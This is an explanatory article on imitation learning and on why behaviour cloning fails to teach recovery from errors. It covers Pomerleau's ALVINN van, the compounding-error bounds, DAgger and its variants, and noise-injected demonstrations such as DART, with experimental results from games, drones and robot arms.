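# Learning to recover from errors by imitation, without a task reward

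## Why copying demonstrations often fails to teach recovery

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from examples of someone or something else doing it. Engineers use it when a skill is easier to show than to program. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) gives the examples of aerobatic flying with a model helicopter, robotic surgery and the gait of a four-legged robot. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the machine's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two by their source of feedback, which is a reward signal in reinforcement learning and the difference between the machine's behaviour and the demonstrations in imitation learning.

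In the simplest kind of imitation learning, a machine only copies good performance. It often cannot recover from its own mistakes, because the demonstrations contain few or no such mistakes.

### A van that left the path

Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built a small neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer a converted Chevrolet van. The network took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels as input and chose one of a range of steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right. It was trained on about four minutes of a person driving the van. For each image, training adjusted the network's output towards the direction the person was steering at that moment.

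In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) compared three versions of this training. He used each version to train a network on 150 metres of a paved bicycle path, then had the network drive a separate 100-metre section at 4 miles per hour. The first network, trained only on the raw camera images, soon drove off the right-hand side of the path.

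Pomerleau blamed the drift on the long right turn at the end of the training stretch, which the network had overlearned, so that it steered right too readily. But a bias to the right does not explain why the van failed to correct itself as it neared the edge. The driver had kept to the middle of the path, so the training data had no views from near the edge and no examples of steering back from there. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* had already listed this as a danger of training on a careful driver.

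Pomerleau decided against having the driver swerve on purpose to demonstrate recovery. The network would learn to leave the road as well as to get back on it, unless someone switched learning off during each swerve and on again for the return. The driver would also have to swerve in many different settings, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

He manufactured the missing views instead. Software shifted and rotated each camera image 14 times, so that the van appeared to stand up to 0.6 metres to one side and to point up to 6 degrees off its real heading. (An earlier version, which Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, described, used sideways shifts only, seven to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres.) Each new image needed a steering direction to go with it, and the driver had not supplied one,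 since the van had never been there. Pomerleau calculated it with a rule known as pure pursuit:

- Find the point that the driver's own steering would have reached a fixed distance ahead, about two to three seconds of travel, and assume that this point lies in the centre of the road.
- Work out how far to the side of that point the van would end up if it drove straight ahead from its pretended position.
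- Steer along the arc that leads from the pretended position to the point. With l for the distance ahead and d for the sideways miss, the arc has radius (l² + d²) / 2d.

Pomerleau's formula for steering the van back on course roughly matches what people do. At 50 kilometres per hour, it corrects a one-metre displacement with a curve of 594 metres' radius, and an earlier study of human drivers measured radii between 511 and 1,194 metres. But although the van learned to follow the road from a driver, Pomerleau chose the recovery formula, and no driver demonstrated it during training.

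The artificially shifted images could also mislead the network. Shifting an image left a blank strip along one side, and Pomerleau's first method of filling it smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear correlated with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by the smear, which never appears in real camera images. A more realistic method of filling the strip cut the average steering error on real test images by 37%.

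Trained with shifted and rotated images, the second network stayed on the path for the whole 100 metres but still drove an average of 28.9 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7. For the third network, Pomerleau added a store of 200 earlier examples to keep the most recent stretch of road from dominating the training images. The average offset fell to 2.7 centimetres and the standard deviation to 14.8. All three networks trained on the same number of images, and only the mix differed. *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* also reports a test on the same stretch with fewer leaves on the path, in which the standard deviation was 7.2 centimetres for the network and 5.5 for a human driver.

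### Whose states the learner trains on

The van is one case of a general problem, and stating the problem takes a few terms.

A *state* is the situation in which a system chooses an action. For the van, that is its position and heading on the path, as far as the camera shows them. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *learner* is the system being trained to copy the behaviour of the *expert*, which can be a person, planner or model. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in a run. A policy's *state distribution* is how often each state occurs when that policy is in control.

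Pomerleau trained the first network by *behaviour cloning*, which is supervised learning of the expert's actions in states the expert visited. Training reduces an *imitation loss*, which measures how much the learner's action differs from the expert's in the same state. The simplest version is 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. A *task reward* instead scores how well the task is going, for example by giving a point for every metre the van stays on the path. Behaviour cloning doesn't use a task reward, so ALVINN's training never measured whether the van was on the path.

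Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the mismatch as a difference between two minimization problems. Behaviour cloning minimizes average imitation loss over the *expert's* state distribution. An engineer wants a policy that minimizes average loss over *its own* state distribution, since those are the states it will have to handle. The second problem is much harder because the state distribution changes as training changes the policy, and without a usable model of the environment, the only way to sample that distribution is to run the policy.

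*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states a learner trained on and the states it encounters when it is in control. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as a gap between the expert's states, on which the learner trains, and the learner's own states, on which its performance depends.

Covariate shift can come from a change in the environment. One ALVINN network trained on a highway with grass along the left side, and its steering error more than doubled on images where a guardrail replaced the grass. Any image classifier can have this problem. In imitation learning, the learner's own actions can also cause covariate shift. Each action helps determine the next state, so a small steering error produces a slightly unfamiliar view, in which a larger error is more likely.

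*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a more direct feedback loop. A self-driving car learns from a human driver, and its inputs include its own previous action. Human drivers who are braking at one instant are nearly always still braking at the next, so the rule "brake if already braking" predicts the demonstrations very well. If the car then brakes once by mistake, that action becomes part of its next input, and the rule makes it keep braking where the human driver would not.

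That example also shows why the usual check in machine learning, measuring error on held-out demonstrations, can miss the problem. Those demonstrations also come from the expert's state distribution, so a policy that mostly repeats its last action will score well on them.

### How bad it can get

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross and colleagues restate the result as follows. Give every step a cost between 0 and 1 according to how badly the task is going, and write J for the expected total cost of a policy over T steps. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the states the expert visits, that the learner picks a different action from the expert. Then

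J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The costs in this inequality measure the learner's performance and play no part in training. The inequality holds for any costs in that range, even if nobody specifies them.

One factor of T arises because the learner can make a mistake at each of the T steps. Until its first mistake, the learner is in states that the expert would also visit, where its chance of a mistake averages ε per step. The chance of at least one mistake over T steps is therefore at most Tε.

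The other factor of T comes from how long the effects of a mistake can last. After a mistake, the learner may be in states that appear nowhere in the demonstrations, and a low error on the expert's states doesn't guarantee anything about its behaviour there. In the worst case, it incurs the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the Tε chance of a mistake by this loss of up to T gives T²ε.

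A learner that copies the expert correctly 999 times in 1,000 (ε = 0.001) has at most a 0.1 chance of making a mistake during a run of T = 100 steps. A mistake adds at most 100 to the cost, so the expected extra cost is at most 10. If the learner recovered from each mistake after one step, the bound would be 0.1. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the bound from 10 to 40. At 1,000 steps it reaches 1,000, the highest cost any policy could have, so it no longer guarantees anything.

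This worst case can occur because ε is an average over the run, so every mistake may fall on the first step. Suppose a learner takes a wrong first action in one run out of ten and otherwise matches the expert in all of the expert's states. Over 100 steps, its ε is 0.001. If a wrong start ruins the whole run and the expert's own cost is zero, the expected extra cost is exactly 10, which equals the bound. Ross and colleagues also cite a less contrived case, from Kääriäinen, in which a learner predicts a sequence one item at a time. It trains with the correct previous item as input but must use its own previous output at test time. With the same ε and T, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, which is roughly half of the bound but nearly fifty times the number expected if errors were isolated.

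Errors compound less than this in many real problems. A learner may act sensibly in states it never trained on, and in some environments a mistake has little effect. Spencer and colleagues point out that if the learner's class of policies includes the expert's, enough data can reduce ε to zero, leaving no errors to compound. They found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on benchmarks that other researchers had used to test remedies for compounding error. Later theoretical work has also identified conditions under which a learner avoids the quadratic penalty without interacting with the expert. T²ε is therefore a poor predictor of how any particular robot will perform, but it shows that a low error rate on demonstrations does not by itself rule out a very bad run.

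### Recovery and accuracy

From here on, *recovery* means behaviour that, after an error or a disturbance, returns the system to states from which it performs about as well as before. This differs from making fewer errors in the first place, which lowers ε in the bound. Recovery acts on the second factor of T by shortening the time over which a mistake worsens performance.

In the worked example, halving the error rate lowers the bound from 10 to 5. If the error rate instead stays the same but the learner gets back on course within five steps of any mistake, the extra cost is roughly five steps times the 0.1 mistakes expected in a run, or 0.5. On long tasks, a learner that can recover from its mistakes may do far better than a more accurate one that cannot.

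Pomerleau's three networks come close to separating steering bias from failure to recover. The second network still tended to steer too far right, but it stayed on the path. Adding a store of older examples then removed most of the bias. The separation isn't clean, because the shifted images also varied the steering directions in the training data, which probably weakened the bias. Still, the second network kept bringing the van back after it drifted right, which the first did not do.

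Recovery must also be possible from the state the learner has reached. Ross and colleagues describe an expert as able to recover from the learner's mistakes if, within a few steps of taking over, it reaches about the same states as if it had been in control from the start. Any competent driver can do this when a van is half a metre off the centre line, but no driver can when it is upside down in a ditch, so copying demonstrations can't teach recovery from there.

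Even when recovery is possible, the learner has to find out how to do it, and a very good expert's demonstrations may show little of this. Pomerleau observed that the driver's accuracy kept the variety of situations in the raw data narrow. A clumsier driver would have shown more corrections, but also more drifting, which the network would have copied too. Pomerleau's formula could fill the gap because the geometry of a camera above a flat road is simple and steering back to the middle is an adequate response. Few tasks are this simple, so other methods have to get the missing knowledge elsewhere, for instance by asking the expert about the learner's mistakes, or by pushing the expert off course and recording the response.

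### Three claims that are easy to run together

A van that drifts towards the edge and then steers back behaves as if it were aiming for the middle of the road. Nobody rewarded it for getting there. It is tempting to conclude that error correction needs neither rewards nor goals, but that conclusion mixes at least three claims:

- The learner gets no task reward.
- The learner's training maximizes no reward of any kind.
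- The trained policy does not pursue outcomes.

Whether a method learns without a task reward depends on what information goes into training, and this is usually easy to check. ALVINN qualifies because its training never used a score for good driving. The training still included knowledge of the task. Pomerleau calculated steering directions that would bring the van to the centre of the road, so he built in a view of where the van should be, which he supplied as a correct answer for each image.

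Any loss can be relabelled as a negative reward, so a more useful way to distinguish training procedures is by whether they give an action *credit for later consequences*, meaning that what happens on later steps affects whether training favours the action. Behaviour cloning gives no such credit, because it compares the network's output for each image with a fixed answer, whatever the van would have done next. But suppose a designer scores a learner at every step for its resemblance to the expert and trains it to maximize the total over a whole run. The learner is then maximizing a reward, though not a task reward, and it can benefit from an action that looks slightly wrong if that action makes closer resemblance possible later.

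*Outcome pursuit* means choosing actions because they are expected to bring about a particular result. Whether a finished policy does this depends on how it works internally, which its behaviour may not reveal. Pomerleau examined ALVINN's network and found, for example, a unit that responded to a road-shaped patch on the left of the image and pushed the output towards a sharp left turn. Such a connection steers the van back to the middle without predicting where the van will end up. The pure-pursuit formula used such a prediction, but only when preparing the training data.

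ALVINN had four or five units between its input and its output. Larger networks are much harder to read, and how they were trained only partly indicates what they compute. A policy trained on a task reward may just react to its input without comparing possible outcomes. But if a large enough network is trained, without a reward, to copy a planner that picks each move by comparing where the different moves lead, it could in principle learn to make a similar comparison, because that may be the most reliable way to predict the planner's choices.

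## Dataset aggregation: asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Pomerleau could calculate how to steer back to the middle of a flat road. Most tasks have no known formula for recovering, but there is often an expert who knows what to do from a bad position. In dataset aggregation, usually called DAgger, the learner takes control and the expert says what action they would have taken in each state the learner reaches. These answers become training data.

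### Two earlier methods

A year before DAgger, Ross and Bagnell proposed two other ways to train a learner on the states it reaches itself. *Forward training* learns a separate policy for every step of the task. The expert demonstrates the first step, and the learner trains a policy on it. The learner then takes the first step with that policy, and the expert takes the second, which provides training data for a second policy. This continues up to step T. Bagnell (2015) explains in *An Invitation to Imitation* that each policy is therefore used on the same distribution of states it was trained on, so a later policy can learn from the expert how to repair an earlier one's errors. But training can't stop until every step has its own policy, and one lap of the racing game described below has about 1,000 steps.

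The other method, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), phases the expert out. At first the expert makes every decision. In each round, the learner trains a new policy to copy the expert in the states that the current mixture of expert and learned policies visits. The new policy then takes over a small fraction α (the mixing rate) of the decisions the expert still makes. After n rounds, the nth policy has a share of α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ and the expert keeps (1 − α)ⁿ. When training ends, the expert drops out and the policies divide its remaining share in proportion to their own.

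The finished system picks one of its policies at random at every step, and the early ones stay in the mixture. After 20 rounds with α = 0.1, it uses its first policy, which trained only on states the expert visited, on about 11% of steps and its newest on about 1.5%. Ross and colleagues objected that some policies in the mixture are worse than others and that the resulting controller may be unstable.

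### The loop

DAgger keeps a single policy and mixes the data instead:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the expert's states and actions. This is ordinary behaviour cloning.
2. The current policy takes control and runs the task. A computer records every state it visits, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. For each recorded state, the expert gives the action they would take there. This is the state's *label*.
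4. The new pairs of state and label join all the pairs from earlier rounds.
5. The learner trains a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

Early policies are often bad enough to reach states a better policy would never see, so Ross and colleagues allow the expert to share control during step 2. In round i, the expert controls a randomly chosen fraction βᵢ of the time steps, and the learner controls the rest. The fraction can shrink by a constant factor each round (βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹ for some p below 1), or the expert can control all of the first round and none of the later ones. The theory only requires that the average of βᵢ over all rounds tend to zero as the number of rounds grows.

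Suppose the van drifts 60 centimetres to the left of the path's centre while its policy is steering. The driver labels the camera image from that position with a steering direction, say moderately right. In the version of DAgger without shared control, the van keeps following its own policy instead of the label, and the driver labels the next image too.

So the training data consist only of states and the expert's action for each. They don't include a score for the run, or any information about which earlier action caused the drift, how bad it is to be 60 centimetres off centre, or what would have happened if the van had followed the label. The learner's behaviour determines which states the expert labels, but the learner fits each label separately, so no action gets credit for its later consequences.

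### Why the process settles down

The labels from one round cover the states the current policy visits, but retraining produces a different policy, which visits different states. A learner trained only on the latest round might learn to correct a drift to the left, forget how to correct a drift to the right, and keep alternating between the two errors.

Ross and colleagues dealt with this by treating DAgger as a case of *online learning*. Kakade and Sun's lecture slides, *Interactive Imitation Learning*, present online learning as a game played in rounds. In each round, the player picks a decision, and an opponent then reveals a loss function that assigns a loss to every possible decision. The player's *regret* is their total loss minus the total loss of the single decision that would have been best over all the rounds. A method is *no-regret* if its average regret per round goes to zero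 as the number of rounds grows. A no-regret player can still have a large loss in every round, so long as no fixed decision would have done much better.

One such method is Follow-the-Leader, in which the player picks the decision with the lowest total loss over the rounds so far. It is no-regret when the losses are strongly convex, meaning roughly that each loss curves upward by at least some minimum amount everywhere. The average regret after N rounds then shrinks about as fast as log(N)/N.

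In DAgger, the decision in round i is a policy, and the loss is the imitation loss averaged over the states which that policy visits. Retraining on all the data collected so far is Follow-the-Leader. The argument then takes four steps:

- Each policy's loss in its own round measures how badly it copies the expert in states it got itself into.
- The average of these losses over N rounds equals the average regret plus the loss of the best single policy in hindsight, which Ross and colleagues write as ε_N.
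- The average regret shrinks towards zero, so the average loss ends up at about ε_N or below.
- At least one of the N policies is no worse than the average. That policy copies the expert with a loss of about ε_N or less on its own state distribution.

*DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), notes from a lecture by Bagnell, gives an intuition for why the policy stops changing. Each new batch of labels is a smaller share of the collected data. With equal batches, the newest is half of the data in round two but a twentieth in round 20, so the policy and the states it visits change less and less.

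The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last, although Bagnell writes that using the last is usually good enough. The number of rounds required grows roughly in proportion to T if each round includes unlimited runs, and with T² in the version Ross and colleagues proved for a few runs per round. But in practice they needed only 20 rounds or fewer on tasks of about 150 to 1,000 steps.

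### When the collected data are too hard to fit

The guarantee's weak point is ε_N, because doing as well as the best policy in hindsight helps little if every available policy is bad. As Bagnell describes it, the guarantee is that either the learner can no longer fit the growing collection of labels, or one of its policies copies the expert well over the whole run. Formal no-regret results also cover only some kinds of learner, such as linear predictors and kernel machines, and not neural networks in general, although Bagnell judges that DAgger works remarkably well beyond the cases with proofs.

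*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) constructs a small example in which DAgger gets stuck permanently. A robot makes three choices between left and right, and it can follow only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at the start. A quarter of the time, that move slips and puts the robot on the right-hand branch, where the expert goes right twice. Otherwise the robot lands on the left-hand branch, where the expert goes left twice. "Always left" is the better policy because it disagrees with the expert 0.5 times per run on average, compared with once for "always right".

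Now suppose training begins with a single demonstration that contains the slip. The expert's actions were left, right, right, so the policy that matches most of them is "always right". The robot runs that policy, ends up on the right-hand branch every time, and collects the same three labels in every later round, so it never learns to go left. Behaviour cloning would learn to go left given more demonstrations, because three-quarters of them go left throughout.

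This doesn't contradict the theory. "Always right" was the best single policy on the states the robot visited, so the robot has no regret. Getting stuck also depends on the robot having a very limited set of policies to choose from, because a policy that could go left at the start and right on the right-hand branch would match every label. It also takes bad luck with the first data. With four starting demonstrations instead of one, the chance of getting stuck falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256.

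### From copying well to performing well

A low imitation loss on the learner's own states doesn't guarantee good performance, since some mistakes do much more harm than others. To relate loss to performance, Ross and colleagues imagine the expert taking over from the learner partway through a run, then move the switch later one step at a time.

Call the policy that uses the learner for the first t steps and the expert for the rest "hybrid t". Hybrid 0 is the expert alone and hybrid T is the learner alone. The gap in expected total cost between them is the sum of T small gaps:

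J(learner) − J(expert) = [J(hybrid 1) − J(hybrid 0)] + [J(hybrid 2) − J(hybrid 1)] + … + [J(hybrid T) − J(hybrid T−1)].

Take the gap between hybrid t and hybrid t−1. Under both, the learner controls everything before step t, so the state at step t comes from the learner's own distribution. Under both, the expert controls everything after step t. The only difference is who acts at step t itself. If the learner picks the expert's action there, the gap is zero. If it picks another action, the gap is at most u, the *recoverability constant*, which is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. (It is small on an open field and large on a cliff path, in an example from Duisterhof and colleagues.)

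Write εₜ for the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step t. Each small gap is then at most uεₜ, and adding up all T of them gives

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε,

where ε is the average of the εₜ. The full theorem for DAgger puts ε_N in place of ε and adds a constant that doesn't grow with T.

In the earlier example, the learner had ε = 0.001 and T = 100. If u = 5, its expected extra cost is at most 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5, compared with a bound of 10 for behaviour cloning. Doubling the run to 200 steps only doubles this bound, to 1.

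The value of u depends on how well the expert recovers from a mistake, but the expert takes over only in the proof, not when the learner is in use. After a real mistake, the learner is still in its own state distribution, where on average it rarely disagrees with the expert, so it mostly makes the expert's recovery moves itself. When it doesn't, the sum already includes that disagreement.

The comparison of 0.5 with 10 favours DAgger because it assumes the same error rate for both methods. DAgger's ε is measured on the learner's states instead of the expert's, and these include states where the right action may be harder to predict. If ε is 0.02 on the learner's states instead of 0.001, the bound is back at 10. The bound is also 10 if a single mistake can ruin the whole run, so that u is 100. Kakade and Sun give this as the worst case, in which DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of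 behaviour cloning. The algorithm is the same in every case, and running it does not require knowing u.

### Tests in two video games

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a 3D racing game. The track they used floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point, and the game then puts it back in the centre. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and a person demonstrated the steering with a joystick. Five times a second, a simple learner calculated a steering angle as a weighted sum of the colour values in a screenshot shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, and training ran for 20 rounds. With DAgger, the person controlled the kart only on the first lap.

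Behaviour cloning did not improve with more expert laps. The laps were all very similar, so another one taught the learner nothing about getting back from the edge. Bagnell puts the learner's failures at three or four a lap and rules out both an overly simple model and memorization of the training data as causes. A weighted sum was adequate for predicting the driver's steering, and the error on held-out images was close to the error on the training images.

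With the same kind of controller and the same amount of data, SMILe still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. After five rounds, DAgger's policy almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. DAgger also drove more smoothly, which fits with SMILe picking a policy at random at every step. A weighted sum of pixel colours was enough to stay on the track, so behaviour cloning had failed for lack of the right data.

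*Super Mario Bros.* was harder. Mario runs through a stage, jumping over gaps and obstacles and avoiding enemies. The simulator generated random stages that an average person finds fairly easy, with a 60-second limit. The expert was a planning program. The learner used four linear classifiers, one for each of the buttons left, right, jump and speed. Their input was 27,152 yes-or-no features, nearly all describing the contents of each cell in a 22-by-22 grid around Mario over the last four images. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 labelled states, and a completed stage produced about 150.

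Ross and colleagues measured the average distance Mario covered before dying, running out of time or finishing a stage of 4,200 to 4,300 units. Behaviour cloning stagnated again, because Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to one. A learner under DAgger also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner then labelled those states with the action that would free Mario, and later policies used it.

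DAgger reached an average distance of about 3,000, roughly 70% of a stage, and did better than SMILe and the related method SEARN at every setting the team tried. Halving the expert's share of control each round gave an average distance of 3,030, only slightly farther than the 2,980 reached when the expert was removed after the first round. Ross and colleagues suspect that without any help, early policies filled the data with nearly identical examples of Mario stuck in one place, while occasional moves by the expert freed him to get into other kinds of trouble. Reducing the expert's share by only a tenth each round gave too much help and slowed learning. The expert was still making about 14% of the decisions in round 20, and performance was still rising when training stopped.

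The team used distance to compare the methods and did not train any policy on it. Distance did play a small indirect role, because the team tried nine rates of decline for the expert's share and reported the best by that measure.

In a third test, the learner read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue to the next. It got 83.6% of letters right after training with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small, probably because the learner's mistakes have little effect on its later inputs. A wrong guess changes only 26 inputs and leaves the 128 pixels of the next letter unchanged, whereas steering a kart wrongly changes the whole view.

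### More labels, or labels in better places?

DAgger usually collects more labels than the initial demonstrations contain, so an improvement might come from quantity alone. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this with a much more complex learner in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*. A robot arm had to push objects aside on a crowded surface until it could grasp a particular one, but the arm kept blocking the camera. The expert was a neural network that received the exact position of every object in a simulator. The learner, also a neural network, received only the camera's view and a forecast of how the pushing should go. The expert labeled each state with its probabilities for 16 possible pushes.

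The team held the number of labels and the amount of training fixed and varied who was in control when the states came up. They tested each policy on 511 new simulated scenes:

| Labels | Who visited the states | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 26,373 | Expert | 66.7% |
| 26,373 | Learner | 87.8% |
| 111,555 | Expert | 78.8% |
| 111,555 | Expert first, then learner (three rounds of DAgger) | 90.7% |

Collecting more than four times as many labels on the expert's states helped less than keeping the number of labels the same but moving them to the learner's states. Most of DAgger's gain came in its first round, which raised success from 66.7% to 87.1%. On a physical arm, the final policy succeeded in 90% of 40 trials, compared with 95% for the expert. The expert had to pull the arm out of the way almost 17 times per trial to see everything.

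The learner in this experiment never trained on a reward, but Boyalakuntla and colleagues trained the expert by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for making the target easier to grasp. Some of what the learner copied therefore came indirectly from a task reward. They also gave up to three times more weight to labels from moments when the robot had little time or travel left. This weighting builds in some knowledge of what matters in the task, though it doesn't score the learner's actions.

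Laskey and colleagues had found a case where the source of the states made no difference. On 100 random grid mazes, a linear classifier did better with DAgger than with behaviour cloning, but decision trees up to 100 levels deep reached the expert's performance equally fast with either. They concluded that a flexible enough learner may not need DAgger, given enough data. The 2026 result goes against this as a general rule, since a neural network is very flexible but still did much worse when trained on the expert's states. The mazes were probably too easy to show a difference, because each had only 225 cells and random slips knocked the expert off course on 16% of moves, so the expert's own runs included many recoveries.

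### What it asks of the expert

DAgger needs an expert who can label any state the learner gets into, as often as the learner gets there. *When and What to Teach* (2026), a paper on software agents that use websites, lists this unrestricted access as one of its assumptions. In the kart experiment, 15 rounds require about 15,000 labels. Providing them in real time would take 50 minutes of steering, nearly all of it in a kart that doesn't respond to the expert.

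Later methods reduce the number of labels by asking the expert only in selected states. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, ThriftyDAgger asks for help in unfamiliar states, where several separately trained policies disagree, and in risky ones, where the estimated chance of completing the task is low. The risk test uses a prediction of task success to decide when to ask, but the expert still supplies a demonstration of what to do. *VR-DAgger* (2026) instead saves the supervisor time. The supervisor reviews two-second clips from moments when the policy was most uncertain, rather than watching whole runs to find the failures. This cut the time per example by roughly 40% over three manipulation tasks, for instance from 20.5 to 12.5 seconds on one that involved a pan.

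DAgger also poses a safety problem on real machines, though not in video games, because it has to let a half-trained policy get into bad states to collect labels for them. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) attributes the danger to the expert labeling the robot's actions without having full control of the robot.

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, ran into this problem when they used DAgger to teach a 420-gram drone to fly between trees. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed while a linear controller turned the camera image into a sideways velocity. The pilot's own flights had the same gap as the Mario planner's data, because the pilot avoided trees early and so made no hard turns close to a trunk. From the second round on,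 the drone flew itself while the pilot moved a joystick that had no effect on it. To prevent crashes, the team let the pilot take over or force a landing, which left the moments just before a collision out of the data. They argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as the learner can learn a policy that stays within the safe region.

The pilot also gave worse commands when labeling recordings than when flying. The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but couldn't easily judge how far to push the stick without seeing the drone react, and tended to turn too sharply. Performance could drop quickly once the learner began to copy these turns. The pilot's commands also came late, because the pilot had to respond to the drone's sudden moves instead of planning ahead. The team drew a line on the video to show roughly where the joystick command would take the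 drone, and let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed.

With these fixes, the drone learned in three rounds to avoid every obstacle in an indoor course of artificial trees. In a dense forest, with about one tree per 3-by-3-metre square, it flew an average of about 40 metres between failures of any kind, compared with about 80 for the pilot. Many of the remaining failures happened because the controller had no memory of earlier images, so no label could have prevented them. The drone would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one.

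Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger can do worse than plain copying when people label the robot's runs after the fact. Ten students from the University of California, Berkeley taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by driving the arm with a game controller. They then gave 40 more and, separately, used a mouse to label 40 of the robot's own runs from video at half speed. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, while those trained with DAgger, on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled runs, succeeded about 40% of the time.

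Harder states may explain part of that gap, since the robot's own runs took it to places where it had to back up or turn sharply. But the labels were also poor. Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to drive the arm again and then label the recordings of their own driving. Reliable labels would have matched the driving commands, but the correlation between them was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was a small pilot study with one interface, but *RoboCopilot* (2025), on teaching two-armed robots, also describes relabelling after the fact as difficult for people, particularly for tasks that involve handling objects.

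A program acting as the expert doesn't get tired or need to feel the controls, so it can avoid tedium and bad labels. Kakade and Sun describe an off-road racing car, built by Pan and colleagues, that carried expensive sensors and a powerful computer during training. A planner used them to choose the steering and throttle, and the learner was trained to make the same choices from a cheap camera's images. But somebody first has to build a program that can already do the task, at least when it has better information than the learner will have.

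## Noise-injected demonstrations: making the expert recover

In noise injection, a computer adds noise to the expert's commands before they reach the machine, the expert corrects the resulting errors, and the learner copies the corrections. The expert stays in control throughout, whereas DAgger puts a half-trained learner in control and relies on labels that people often give badly.

### Disturbing the controls

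At each step, the expert chooses an action, and the computer adds random noise to it before the machine executes it. The training data pair the state with the action the expert chose, without the noise. Suppose a van driver is steering straight ahead and the noise turns the wheel slightly to the left. The recorded action for that moment is still "straight ahead". A second later the van is left of centre and the driver steers right, so the data now include a correction.

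Injecting noise avoids Pomerleau's objection to swerving on purpose, because the computer causes the swerve and the driver's recorded actions don't include it. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) describes this method for a self-driving vehicle. The noise changed slowly, so that the vehicle drifted off course instead of jittering.

Noise-injected demonstrations work better when the labels are the actions the expert intended rather than the noisy actions it executed. In *PDP*, Truong, Piseno and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated human figure to stay upright after a push. A learner that copied undisturbed experts stayed up in 3.36% of trials. Adding noise to the experts' actions raised this to about 60% with the noisy actions as labels, and to 100% with the intended actions as labels. On a second task, following recorded human movements, noisy labels did slightly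 worse than no noise (64.5% against 68.8%), while intended actions reached 93.5%. The team also started some episodes with the figure out of position, so noise may not account for the whole gain.

With noise injection, the learner never controls the machine during data collection, so the method only approximates the learner's state distribution. DAgger samples that distribution directly. A disturbed expert visits states near its own path, and these are useful to the extent that the learner's mistakes would lead to similar states.

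As in behaviour cloning, no action gets credit for its later consequences, but the expert does experience them. A pilot flying with injected noise can see how the drone responds and adjust, unlike the pilot who labelled a drone's flights for DAgger.

### How much noise to add

Too little noise produces few recoveries in the demonstrations, and too much prevents the expert from doing the task. In *DART* (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to calculate how much noise to inject.

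Write L for the learner's expected total imitation loss over a run of T steps, with the loss at each step between 0 and 1. L has one value on the states that the disturbed expert visits, where the learner trains, and another on the states the learner visits when it is in control. The gap between the two is due to covariate shift, and the team proved that

|L(on the disturbed expert's runs) − L(on the learner's runs)| ≤ T √(KL / 2).

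KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here the distributions are over whole runs, meaning complete sequences of states and actions:

KL = average, over the learner's runs, of log [P(run under the learner) / P(run under the disturbed expert)].

The KL divergence is zero if the learner and the disturbed expert produce the same runs equally often. It is infinite if the learner produces some runs that the disturbed expert never could.

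The proof has two steps. The total loss on any run is between 0 and T, so its average can differ between the two distributions by at most T times their *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of runs. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(KL / 2). With T = 100, a KL of 0.02 limits the gap to 10. A KL of 2 limits it only to 100, which is uninformative because the total loss can't exceed 100.

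Minimizing the KL divergence doesn't require a model of the environment, because the probabilities of the starting state and the environment's responses are the same whoever is in control, so they cancel out of the ratio. The noise can change only how probable the learner's actions are under the disturbed expert. The best noise makes those actions as probable as possible, so it should resemble the learner's errors.

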